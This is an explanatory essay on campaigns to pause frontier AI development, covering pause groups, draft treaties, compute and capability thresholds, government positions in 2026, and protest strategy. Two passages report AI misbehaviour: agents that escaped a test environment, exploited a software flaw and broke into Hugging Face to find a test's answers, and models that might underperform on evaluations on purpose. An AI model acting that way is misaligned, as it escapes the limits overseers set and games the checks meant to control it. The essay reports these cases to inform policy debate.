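# Campaigns to pause AI development, and what follows a pause

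## What a pause campaign is and where the campaigns stand

A campaign to pause AI development is an organised effort to make companies and governments stop training more capable AI systems, either for a time or until some condition is met. The first large appeal came in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to AI laboratories. Protest groups, research institutes and some legislators in Washington and London have since supported a pause. The campaigns target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most campaigners do not ask companies to switch off chatbots already on sale.

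### Training runs and chips

A model like the one behind ChatGPT starts as a very large set of roughly random numbers. In training, computers show it text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. They do this over trillions of words. Later, the model attempts tasks, and the computers adjust the numbers to make successful approaches more likely. The whole computation is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

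One bill now before the US Congress covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a training run of that size would take one chip nearly 800 years, or 10,000 chips about a month. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so companies pack them into large data centres, each of which uses as much electricity as a town.

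That physical footprint makes a halt conceivable, because a frontier training run, unlike ordinary software development, needs equipment that very few firms can supply. The protest group PauseAI names three of them in its strategy statement, *Theory of Change*. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that TSMC uses. PauseAI argues that if any one of these companies paused, the entire industry would pause. This claim is too strong. Google trains its models on chips of its own design (though TSMC makes those too), and chips already installed would keep working after deliveries stopped, so a supply cut-off would limit the industry's growth well before it stopped development.

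The US already uses the same chokepoint against China. A further US restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported comments made the next day by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He said Chinese firms were ordering few of the chips they could still buy under licence because they were trying to build their own, and that they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the chokepoint still works for now, though it also gives China a continuing reason to find a way around it.

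### Pause, moratorium, ban and slower pacing

A pause is a halt to a defined activity until a set date or until a condition is met. It becomes a moratorium when a government, a profession or a group of states adopts it as a rule. A ban is a halt with no planned end. Under slower pacing, training continues, with compulsory tests or waiting periods between steps.

People often confuse these, and a single proposal can contain more than one. For example, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

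Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to pace AI development but rejects a pause. He wrote that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His legislative outline of 30 November 2026 includes risk assessments before training, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. News reports that describe the heads of the laboratories as "calling for a slowdown" therefore do not show support for the campaigns' main demand.

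President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, and in an executive order of 29 September 2026 he told federal agencies to use the term where the law allows. When American officials speak of an "SI dialogue", they mean talks about AI, not about machines that surpass people.

### The case for a halt and the case against

Campaigners start from the fact that nobody writes the rules by which a frontier model behaves. Training produces them, and developers learn what the model will do largely by testing it. If such a system came to exceed human abilities while pursuing something its makers had not intended, people might be unable to correct it or shut it down, and many campaigners think that human extinction could follow. They saw a much smaller example in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Campaigners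 also argue that competition prevents careful developers from solving the problem alone. According to PauseAI, people inside the laboratories tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to work on capabilities, because the best model commands the highest price and the leading country gains strategic power. A former software engineer at a San Francisco protest told AFP, in a report carried by the Greek news site Enikos, that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. The campaigners therefore want a halt that binds everyone at once.

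Amodei takes the danger seriously but disagrees with the campaigners. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that his company can build it safely, though he adds that it would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Losing those benefits is a drawback even by the campaigners' own account, since Sanders acknowledges AI's value in scientific research and health care. Both camps also agree that whoever stops alone falls behind. Campaigners conclude that governments need a treaty, while their critics conclude that no treaty would hold and that the more responsible party should stay ahead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether states could check on one another and whether they would act on what they found.

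Other critics doubt the risk itself. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. A more careful doubter can accept that control is an unsolved problem but deny that existing systems are anywhere near capable enough to make it fatal. Even a protester at a London march in February 2026 told a reporter he was sceptical that models yet had catastrophic capabilities, though the speed of progress alarmed him. PauseAI states that 86% of AI researchers consider the control problem "real and important", but a researcher can hold that opinion and want more safety research rather than a halt.

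### The groups

PauseAI, founded in 2023, is an international network of volunteers with local chapters. It asks for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It lists protest, lobbying and public information as its methods, but not civil disobedience. A London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates that the next one, in February 2026, drew about 300 at its peak. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" at another march in the city that November.

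Pull the Plug helped to organise the February march. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer. Its central demand is for legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, rather than for a pause. It tries to attract people who worry about jobs, art or data centres as much as those who fear extinction. Extinction Rebellion became known for blocking roads, but Pull the Plug's first big event was a conventional march followed by small-group discussions. The organisers put the day's total attendance at 500.

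Stop AI, a small group founded in 2024 by activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and has gone furthest in direct action. Its members practise non-violent civil disobedience and have accepted arrest for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Stop the AI Race, founded by Michaël Trazzi, uses street demonstrations to campaign mainly for a treaty between the United States and China that would prohibit superintelligence. On 14 November 2026, five days before the two countries' presidents met, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, and the group had announced rallies in some 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin, according to Enikos.

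The Future of Life Institute, an older non-profit founded in 2014, has paid staff and a large endowment, most of it from a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021. It publishes open letters, lobbies legislators and makes grants, but does not take direct action itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, began in 2000 under another name. It spent most of its history on the mathematics of controlling advanced AI, then turned to public advocacy when its leaders concluded that the research would not be ready in time. Its best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute contributes written work rather than running blockades, including a draft international agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

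Turnout has been small, and London regularly sees far bigger crowds for other causes. But the campaigns have more support inside the industry than one would expect from the turnout. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, and one of them said that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

### Governments at the end of 2026

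By early December 2026, none of the American, Chinese or British governments had backed a halt. The American position matters most because several leading laboratories and the chief chip designer are in the United States. President Trump has repeatedly refused to support one. In mid-September he dismissed industry leaders' appeals for a slower pace, asking when the heads of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

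A week later he offered a voluntary alternative. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reported on 30 September in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, and none of its layers limits how large a system a company may train or how soon.

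The Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is the one bill in Congress that would impose a halt. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) gives its terms. The pause would cover systems at or above the 10²⁵ threshold and last until a new department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. The head of that department would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. By outside estimates, OpenAI passed the threshold with GPT-4 in 2023, so the pause would affect many products now in use. They could stay on the market, but the text, read literally, would stop developers from retraining them even to fix a fault. Reckless breaches of certain provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison.

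The Senate version (S. 5493) and the House version (H.R. 10538) both went to committee in a Republican-controlled Congress, where they had little chance of passing. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to revive his in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*. A narrower bill with sponsors in both parties, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a single company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

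British campaigners have made about as much progress. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach.

China's government talks about controlling AI and also calls for wider access to it. Xi Jinping has promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capacity. In July 2026 Beijing launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which soon had 37 members, most of them from the Global South. The kind of halt campaigners want would conflict with that programme.

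The two powers do at least talk, and they held a first AI dialogue in September 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, they announced further exchanges on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The two official texts use different names for the talks, "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American one and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. That would be useful groundwork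 for verification, in which each party to a halt checks that the others have stopped, though neither government has described it that way.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged joint work to keep AI under human control.

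Trump told leaders at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington the next day, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this remark as a new move for him. The two positions are compatible if he objects to multilateral rules but not to a deal between two leaders. He gave no content, date or method for the guardrails. The announced results did not include the treaty that the San Francisco protesters had asked for. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

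## What the campaigns ask for

A demand for a halt has four parts: what must stop, above what threshold, who must stop, and until when. If campaigners leave one unspecified, someone who may not share their aims decides it later.

Campaigns differ widely in what they ask for. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), has 31,810 signatures. PauseAI keeps a treaty proposal on its website and revises it occasionally; the February 2025 version contains detailed thresholds (PauseAI, 2025). The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, along with the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, developed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Under that treaty,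 AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when development had to stop.

| Text | What stops | Above what threshold | Who must stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Training | "More powerful than GPT-4", with no number | All AI laboratories; governments step in if they refuse | At least six months |
| PauseAI, 2025 version | Training of general AI; release also needs approval | Any one of: 10¹² parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP, or an expected score above 86% on the MMLU exam | All countries, by treaty; single countries can begin | Until people can build it safely and control it democratically, possibly never |
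| Future of Life Institute, 2025 Statement | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence itself | Not specified | Not before scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Conditional Treaty | Development with unacceptable risk | A compute threshold for audits; the institutes' judgement for the halt | Member states, which must include the US and China | By implication, until the institutes find the risk acceptable |

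### Where the texts differ

The 2023 letter is most exact about the length of the pause, but "at least 6 months" sets only a minimum. It gives no numerical measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's newest model. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The institute did not choose a threshold, and it conceded that the safety rules and new regulators it hoped for would take longer than six months. The letter also sets a much more demanding condition, that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. People who wanted a six-month pause and people who wanted a halt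 until researchers had solved the control problem could therefore both sign it.

The letter was addressed to every laboratory, but the pause it proposed would have affected them unequally. A company still behind GPT-4 could have kept training up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI waited. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up. That is a fair answer for a six-month pause, but it doesn't address the problem for a ten-year one.

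PauseAI's proposal is closer to a draft rule. It covers any system that meets one of three tests: its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the operations used in training, or its expected score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The 86% threshold on MMLU is roughly GPT-4's score. An earlier version, PauseAI (2024), named GPT-4 as the limit and used the same 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. But GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, so a company that repeated it exactly would have broken a rule against exceeding GPT-4. Both versions would also let an international agency approve or refuse training runs for models above a far smaller size, such as 1 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone.

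PauseAI has given two answers about who must stop. In its 2024 and 2025 texts, it urges individual countries, especially the United States or California, to impose a pause "right now", and then explains that no country will hold back for long unless the others do. In 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, objected that a pause would leave the technology for other nations to exploit. The director of PauseAI UK, Joseph Miller, replied in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that no serious advocate wanted Britain to shut down its industry unilaterally. The two answers are compatible if a national halt is a short first step towards a treaty, but an opponent can easily quote the first without the second.

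The proposal's conditions for ending the pause have become stricter. A later version, PauseAI (2026), would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the release of even a *safe* superhuman system, including because of the instructions it receives or the values its makers give it. Solving the technical problem would therefore not be enough to end all the restrictions. PauseAI also accepts that the problem may have no solution, in which case the training should never resume, so the pause could become a ban without anyone voting for one.

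The 30-word 2025 Statement does not specify which of today's training runs count as "development". No superintelligent system exists yet, so no company would have to withdraw a product. Until a company built superintelligence, it could truthfully say that each new model was not superintelligent. The phrase "not lifted before" makes scientific consensus and public support necessary for ending the prohibition, but not sufficient.

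That openness probably helped it to spread. The Future of Life Institute counts 134,015 signatures, four times as many as for the 2023 letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. TheZvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the institute's own polling, 64% agreed with the position and 5% supported the status quo. Because the statement is one short sentence, legislators can learn little from this agreement about which law those people would accept.

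The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposes two thresholds. Above a set amount of computation, a developer would have to submit to audits of its models, information security and management. Development would stop only if the institutes found the risks unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory would ideally apply this to private and state projects, both civilian and military. As an example of a quantified risk limit, it cites the US nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of core damage in new reactors below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that figure because they know how pumps and valves fail. Nobody can yet produce a comparable figure for losing control of an AI system, so the institutes would have to rely on judgement, which an unwilling government could dispute more easily.

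### How a fixed limit loosens

A cap on training size has a practical advantage over the alternatives because a developer knows how many operations a run will need before starting it, and an inspector can estimate the number from the chips used and how long they run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is a draft treaty built around such a cap.

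The weakness is that a given number of operations buys more every year. Researchers find better training methods, cleaner data and more efficient designs, and a later model matches an earlier one with less computation. Suppose that a treaty fixes the cap at *C* and that efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap is worth

*C* × *g*ᵗ

operations by the methods of the day the treaty took effect. If efficiency improves 3 times a year, a fixed cap buys 9 times as much effective training after two years. At 6 times a year it buys 36 times as much. A limit of 10²⁵ would then permit the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁵ in the first case and 3.6 × 10²⁶ in the second, though nobody had touched the text.

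Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, or about 50 times the cap. At 3 times a year, developers would need about 3.6 years from that release, until early 2029, to reproduce such a model within the cap. At 6 times a year, they would need about 2.2 years, until the autumn of 2027. Both rates are rough, and a halt would probably lower them because developers confirm many improvements with large experiments that the cap would forbid, though small experiments would continue.

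Over the same years, the largest training runs grew far beyond the limit. When PauseAI adopted 10²⁵ operations as its limit, that was half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and it is now a fiftieth of Grok 4's. The rule would therefore restrict leading companies much more than it would have in 2024, even though it now gives less protection against a fixed level of danger.

A regulator could keep the effective limit constant by lowering the numerical limit each year. After two years, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ at the slower rate of progress, or 2.8 × 10²³ at the faster one, which is close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Fewer than 300 H100 chips could reach that lowest limit in a month, compared with roughly 10,000 for the original. Many universities and mid-sized companies could assemble that many chips, so the argument that only a handful of firms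 need watching would no longer hold.

The Sanders-Casar bill leaves the yearly adjustment to the head of a new department. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its draft treaty gives the job to a technical body whose director could make emergency changes for up to thirty days. PauseAI would go further and slow the efficiency gains themselves. It expects that potentially superintelligent models will eventually cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware, so it would limit the publication of better training methods and restrain improvements in chips. In 2025 it compared the publication limits to existing bans on illegal pornography, and its 2026 version compares them to biosecurity research. These demands would affect what researchers may publish and what chip designers may build, as well as a few very large data centres.

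### Computation that a training cap misses

Early proposals for caps assumed that most of the computation in training went into predicting text. Companies have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks. A carefully drafted cap would include this stage, but its computation is harder to count. Most of the operations go into producing the attempts, and that work can look much like answering customers to someone monitoring the chips.

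A developer can also split training into several runs. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the cap, and then adds five rounds of reinforcement learning, each using the same number of operations. If the rule applies to each run separately, every step is legal, though the total is 5.4 × 10²⁵. PauseAI's phrase "used for training" does not specify whether to add the runs together. To prevent this, legislators have to apply the cap to all the operations used to train a model, including those used to train the models it started from.

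A limit on training computation does not cover the computation a model uses when it answers questions. With the same parameters, a model can complete a task it would otherwise fail by writing out a long chain of reasoning first, or by trying the problem a hundred times and keeping the best attempt. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each word fragment it writes, so 10,000 fragments of reasoning take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or one five-billionth of a training cap of 10²⁵.

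Article II of the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes changes made to a model after its main training among the methods it covers. It excludes methods that don't alter the model's parameters, such as prompting. This exclusion is understandable, since a rule against clever prompting would have to apply to every user.

The remaining option is to set the cap well below the level that seems dangerous, to leave a margin for later gains. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and on companies' safety policies, makes a similar argument. If thieves stole a model and its parameters became widely available, nobody could rule out later improvements that made it more dangerous without an expensive new training run. On this reasoning, even a model slightly larger than today's adds to the risk. But a wide margin also forbids many harmless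 models, and their developers will join the opposition.

### Thresholds based on capability

People fear that an AI system might break into power grids, help to make a pathogen or resist correction, so a threshold based on what a system can do fits the danger better than one based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A capability threshold also keeps its meaning when training methods improve.

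The bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities", as Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported. The definition describes the fear very well, but an inspector would have trouble applying it, because it is hard to think of a test that would be safe to complete.

Narrower tests are easier to use. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete it, according to PauseAI. If a treaty had named that test as its threshold, inspectors would have known in 2026 that a model had crossed it. But they would have learned only about the model's hacking ability. A model could pass every hacking test and pose little risk of escaping human control, or fail them all and pose a high risk.

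General exams go out of date. In 2023, only frontier models scored 86% on MMLU, but smaller models soon reached that score, including some trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 86% now covers many systems that few people consider dangerous.

Timing is another difficulty, because testers can measure a capability only once the system has it. PauseAI's proposal therefore refers to *expected* capabilities, so somebody must forecast an exam score before training begins. The developer has the best data for a forecast but also wants permission to proceed. Tests can also understate what a model can do. The testers may not find the right prompts or tools, the developer may not want them to, and a sufficiently capable model might do badly on purpose. PauseAI itself warns against relying on tests alone.

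For these reasons it makes sense to use the two kinds of threshold for different purposes, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does. The size of a training run is a good reason to examine a system closely, because inspectors can check it early and cheaply, but size alone is weak evidence that the system is dangerous. The combination would still miss a small model that turned out to be dangerous, because the model would never reach the auditors.

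### A short slogan or a precise rule

PauseAI's leaders know that their proposal is more complicated than the organisation's name suggests. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs "one clear, defensible demand". They call the pause an instrument for preventing catastrophe and would support a better one if it appeared. They rely on policy organisations to write the rules while the movement creates the political demand.

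This is sensible for thresholds. By the arithmetic above, any number in a slogan would be out of date within two years, and a crowd cannot usefully debate whether reinforcement learning counts towards a total. Opponents could also attack a precise figure, and allies could quarrel over it.

Critics reply that the short version hides a disagreement about what a halt is for, which shows when they ask how it should end. In the discussion below *New report*, a post announcing MIRI's draft treaty on the forum LessWrong, one commenter answered people who doubted the draft because it had no exit plan and because they preferred gradual progress to a thirty-year halt followed by a rush. He argued that anyone able to choose a slow pace now could also choose it after thirty years, though he allowed that circumstances might change in the meantime. All of them took the danger seriously and would have joined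 the same march, but they would have wanted different treaties.

Vague wording can hide disagreement even among experts. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let developers slow down together if they needed to, but it did not call for a pause. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, added that he did not know what form such tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories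 would design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Common Dreams then described the statement as a call for an international body to slow AI development deliberately, which is more than several of its signatories had agreed to.

A campaign can leave the threshold to specialists without misleading anybody, because its supporters mostly want the same thing from it and differ over how to measure it. The end of the halt is harder to leave open without misleading people. "Until we can control it", "for six months" and "never" are all short enough for a placard, and a supporter who believes in one may regard another as a betrayal.

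### The case for aiming only at conditional pauses

Some people who accept that the risk is real think campaigners should ask governments to decide in advance which findings would stop development, and to let it continue until then, instead of asking for an immediate halt. (Promises to stop if rivals stop are also conditional, but on what competitors do rather than on what a model can do.) One possible trigger is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without help. Developers would divide that ability into subtasks and pause once a model could do, say, 80% of them with 80% reliability. They could resume after presenting enough evidence that the danger would not materialise.

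One argument for waiting is that safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so a later halt would give them better models to study. A later halt might also last longer, because the evidence of danger would be clearer and the public more willing to accept the downsides. And at the start, companies would not have to give up anything they are already doing.

A conditional treaty could also attract wider support. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* explains that many people consider an immediate worldwide pause politically unpalatable, because the breakthroughs that would make AI dangerous may still be far off. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, compared the debate to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Such a sceptic can sign a conditional treaty without giving up much, since he expects nothing will ever trigger it. By contrast, according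 to *We're Not Ready*, a campaign for a pause now might produce only a partial one, with mandatory halts in some countries and none in others.

But a conditional pause is harder to explain and easier to manipulate, and it works only if a test reveals the danger in time. The Hugging Face break-in is an awkward example for its supporters because it happened during a test that was supposed to reveal such dangers. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with weakened refusals. The Decoder reported that the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's solutions. Testers can use better isolation, but the case for waiting depends on their being able to examine each more powerful model safely, which is harder to assume as the models improve.

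A pause that takes effect only when a test fails also needs preparation. For the institutes to stop a Chinese or American project that day, inspectors must already have access to it, and both governments must already have agreed to obey. These arrangements are most of what an immediate halt would require. Campaigners who start by asking for a conditional pause don't have to argue for stopping today's training runs, but they still have to win the argument for foreign inspection.

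Despite their different slogans, both camps want an institution that can examine a project and refuse it. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* explains that the group would let its agency approve certain training runs, partly so that safety research could continue. The camps differ over who bears the burden of proof. Under PauseAI's proposal, a developer above the threshold may not train until the agency is satisfied that the system is safe. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the developer may continue until the institutes find that the risk is unacceptable. Evidence about a new model is usually inconclusive, and in that case PauseAI's rule would stop the work while the treaty would let it continue.

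## Pressure on laboratories and governments

A campaign group cannot pass laws or switch off a data centre, so it has to influence the people who run laboratories and governments. It can try to convince them that it is right, or it can make refusal damaging for them. Research on social movements offers a simple model of the second method.

The political scientist Joseph Luders used it to explain why some businesses in the American South agreed to desegregate during the civil rights movement while others held out. In his 2010 book *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, he compares two costs. The disruption cost, *D*, is what a target loses while the protest goes on. The concession cost, *C*, is what it would lose by giving in. The target concedes when

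*D* > *C*.

Downtown shops in Birmingham, Alabama, lost a lot of business in 1963 because Black customers were boycotting them and demonstrations kept other shoppers away. Desegregating the lunch counters cost them less, and in May they agreed to do it. The city's steel mills had much less to fear from a boycott because they did not depend on local shoppers.

In this model, a target with little to lose from protest and a lot to lose from conceding resists. If it has a lot to lose either way, it wavers, delays and makes partial offers. If it has little to lose either way, it tends to do what similar firms do.

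### Why a laboratory holds out

A hypothetical laboratory has revenue of $40 billion a year. Protesters gather outside once a month, and each protest costs the company $200,000 in security and lost work, or $2.4 million a year. Twice a year they also block the entrance and keep 2,000 employees out for half a day. If half a day of an employee's time is worth $2,000, each blockade costs $4 million. The total is $10.4 million a year, or about 0.03% of revenue, and this is an overestimate because many of the employees could work from home.

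The protesters want the company to stop training new models for six months. If it stopped alone, rivals would release better models and customers would leave. If it lost a fifth of a year's revenue, or $8 billion, conceding would cost nearly 800 times as much as enduring the protests, so more protests of the same kind would make no practical difference.

A large boycott would change the comparison more. If half the revenue comes from consumers and a tenth of them leave for a year, the company loses another $2 billion. That still isn't enough to make it concede while its rivals keep training. But if all the laboratories stop together, customers have no better model to switch to, and the cost of conceding might fall to $1 billion. The boycott would then be enough, though the protests alone would not. The figures are invented, but they show why campaigners put so much effort into demands that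 bind every laboratory at once.

Campaigners can also ask for less, such as a promise to pause if everyone else does. A chief executive gives up almost nothing when he makes this promise, because he doesn't expect to have to keep it soon.

Only the disruption that a concession would end counts towards *D*, so the model is harder to apply to a movement with several groups. If a laboratory accepted a six-month pause, PauseAI might stop protesting, but Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban, would presumably continue.

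It also leaves out persuasion. A chief executive who came to believe that his next model might kill people would have a reason to stop even without protests. Much of what the campaigns do makes more sense as an attempt to change minds, including those of employees and voters who can put much more pressure on laboratories and governments than a crowd of protesters can.

### Marches

Transformer put attendance at the London march of 28 February 2026 at 300, and the organisers put it at 500. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking column for the Spectator, Evans (2026) estimated that 100 people attended the warm-up rally for what seems to have been the same event. The marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to support a pause publicly. Amodei rejected a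 pause later that year.

On 21 November, PauseAI's British branch led a march from the BBC to Downing Street. *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) reported hundreds of marchers, while *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS) reported nearly 1,000. Either figure is far more than the few dozen who came in the summer of 2025. Pull the Plug then called another march for 5 December.

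In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race planned a march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for 21 March 2026. According to SFist, its one demand was that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other laboratory did the same. SFist objected that this would require all the Chinese companies to agree too, which seemed impossible. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined one of the group's marches, liked the demand because a company could conceivably meet it, and wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a participant recalled that far more people were relaxing in Dolores Park, where the 21 March route ended, than had marched.

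The group's fourth demonstration since March, on 14 November, drew about 100 people in Paris, by the organisers' count, in addition to the 150 in San Francisco, according to *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, an AFP report in La Nación. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported for the local station KTVU that a weekday rally in September outside Dreamforce, a large software conference, drew about two dozen. So the American protests have spread to more cities but are not yet large in San Francisco, where the companies are.

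Employees see these protests, but it is hard to tell what they think of them. At a small demonstration against military AI outside OpenAI in early 2026, people entering and leaving the building carefully avoided looking at the protesters, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

Meanwhile, conceding to campaigners has probably become harder. Africanews' *US* (2026) reported that demonstrators gathered outside Anthropic's offices in November, just after the company had first sold shares to the public. The new shareholders bought a stake in a growing business, and managers who halted training would have to explain that decision to them. A listing also gives campaigners new investors to approach, such as pension funds, though these would need a financial reason to listen.

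### Hunger strikes, disrupted events and blockades

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had left the group the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He demanded that its managers and employees immediately stop what he called their reckless actions. Michaël Trazzi began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. Reichstadter continued for 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. Morgan (2026) reported in UnHerd that neither company responded, but that several national and technology publications covered the strikes.

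The protesters could not control that coverage. Futurism reported what Reichstadter wanted, but it also reported that some scholars thought human-level AI was decades away and that the companies were exaggerating the race to impress investors and regulators. A reader could finish the article more suspicious of the companies but less worried about extinction.

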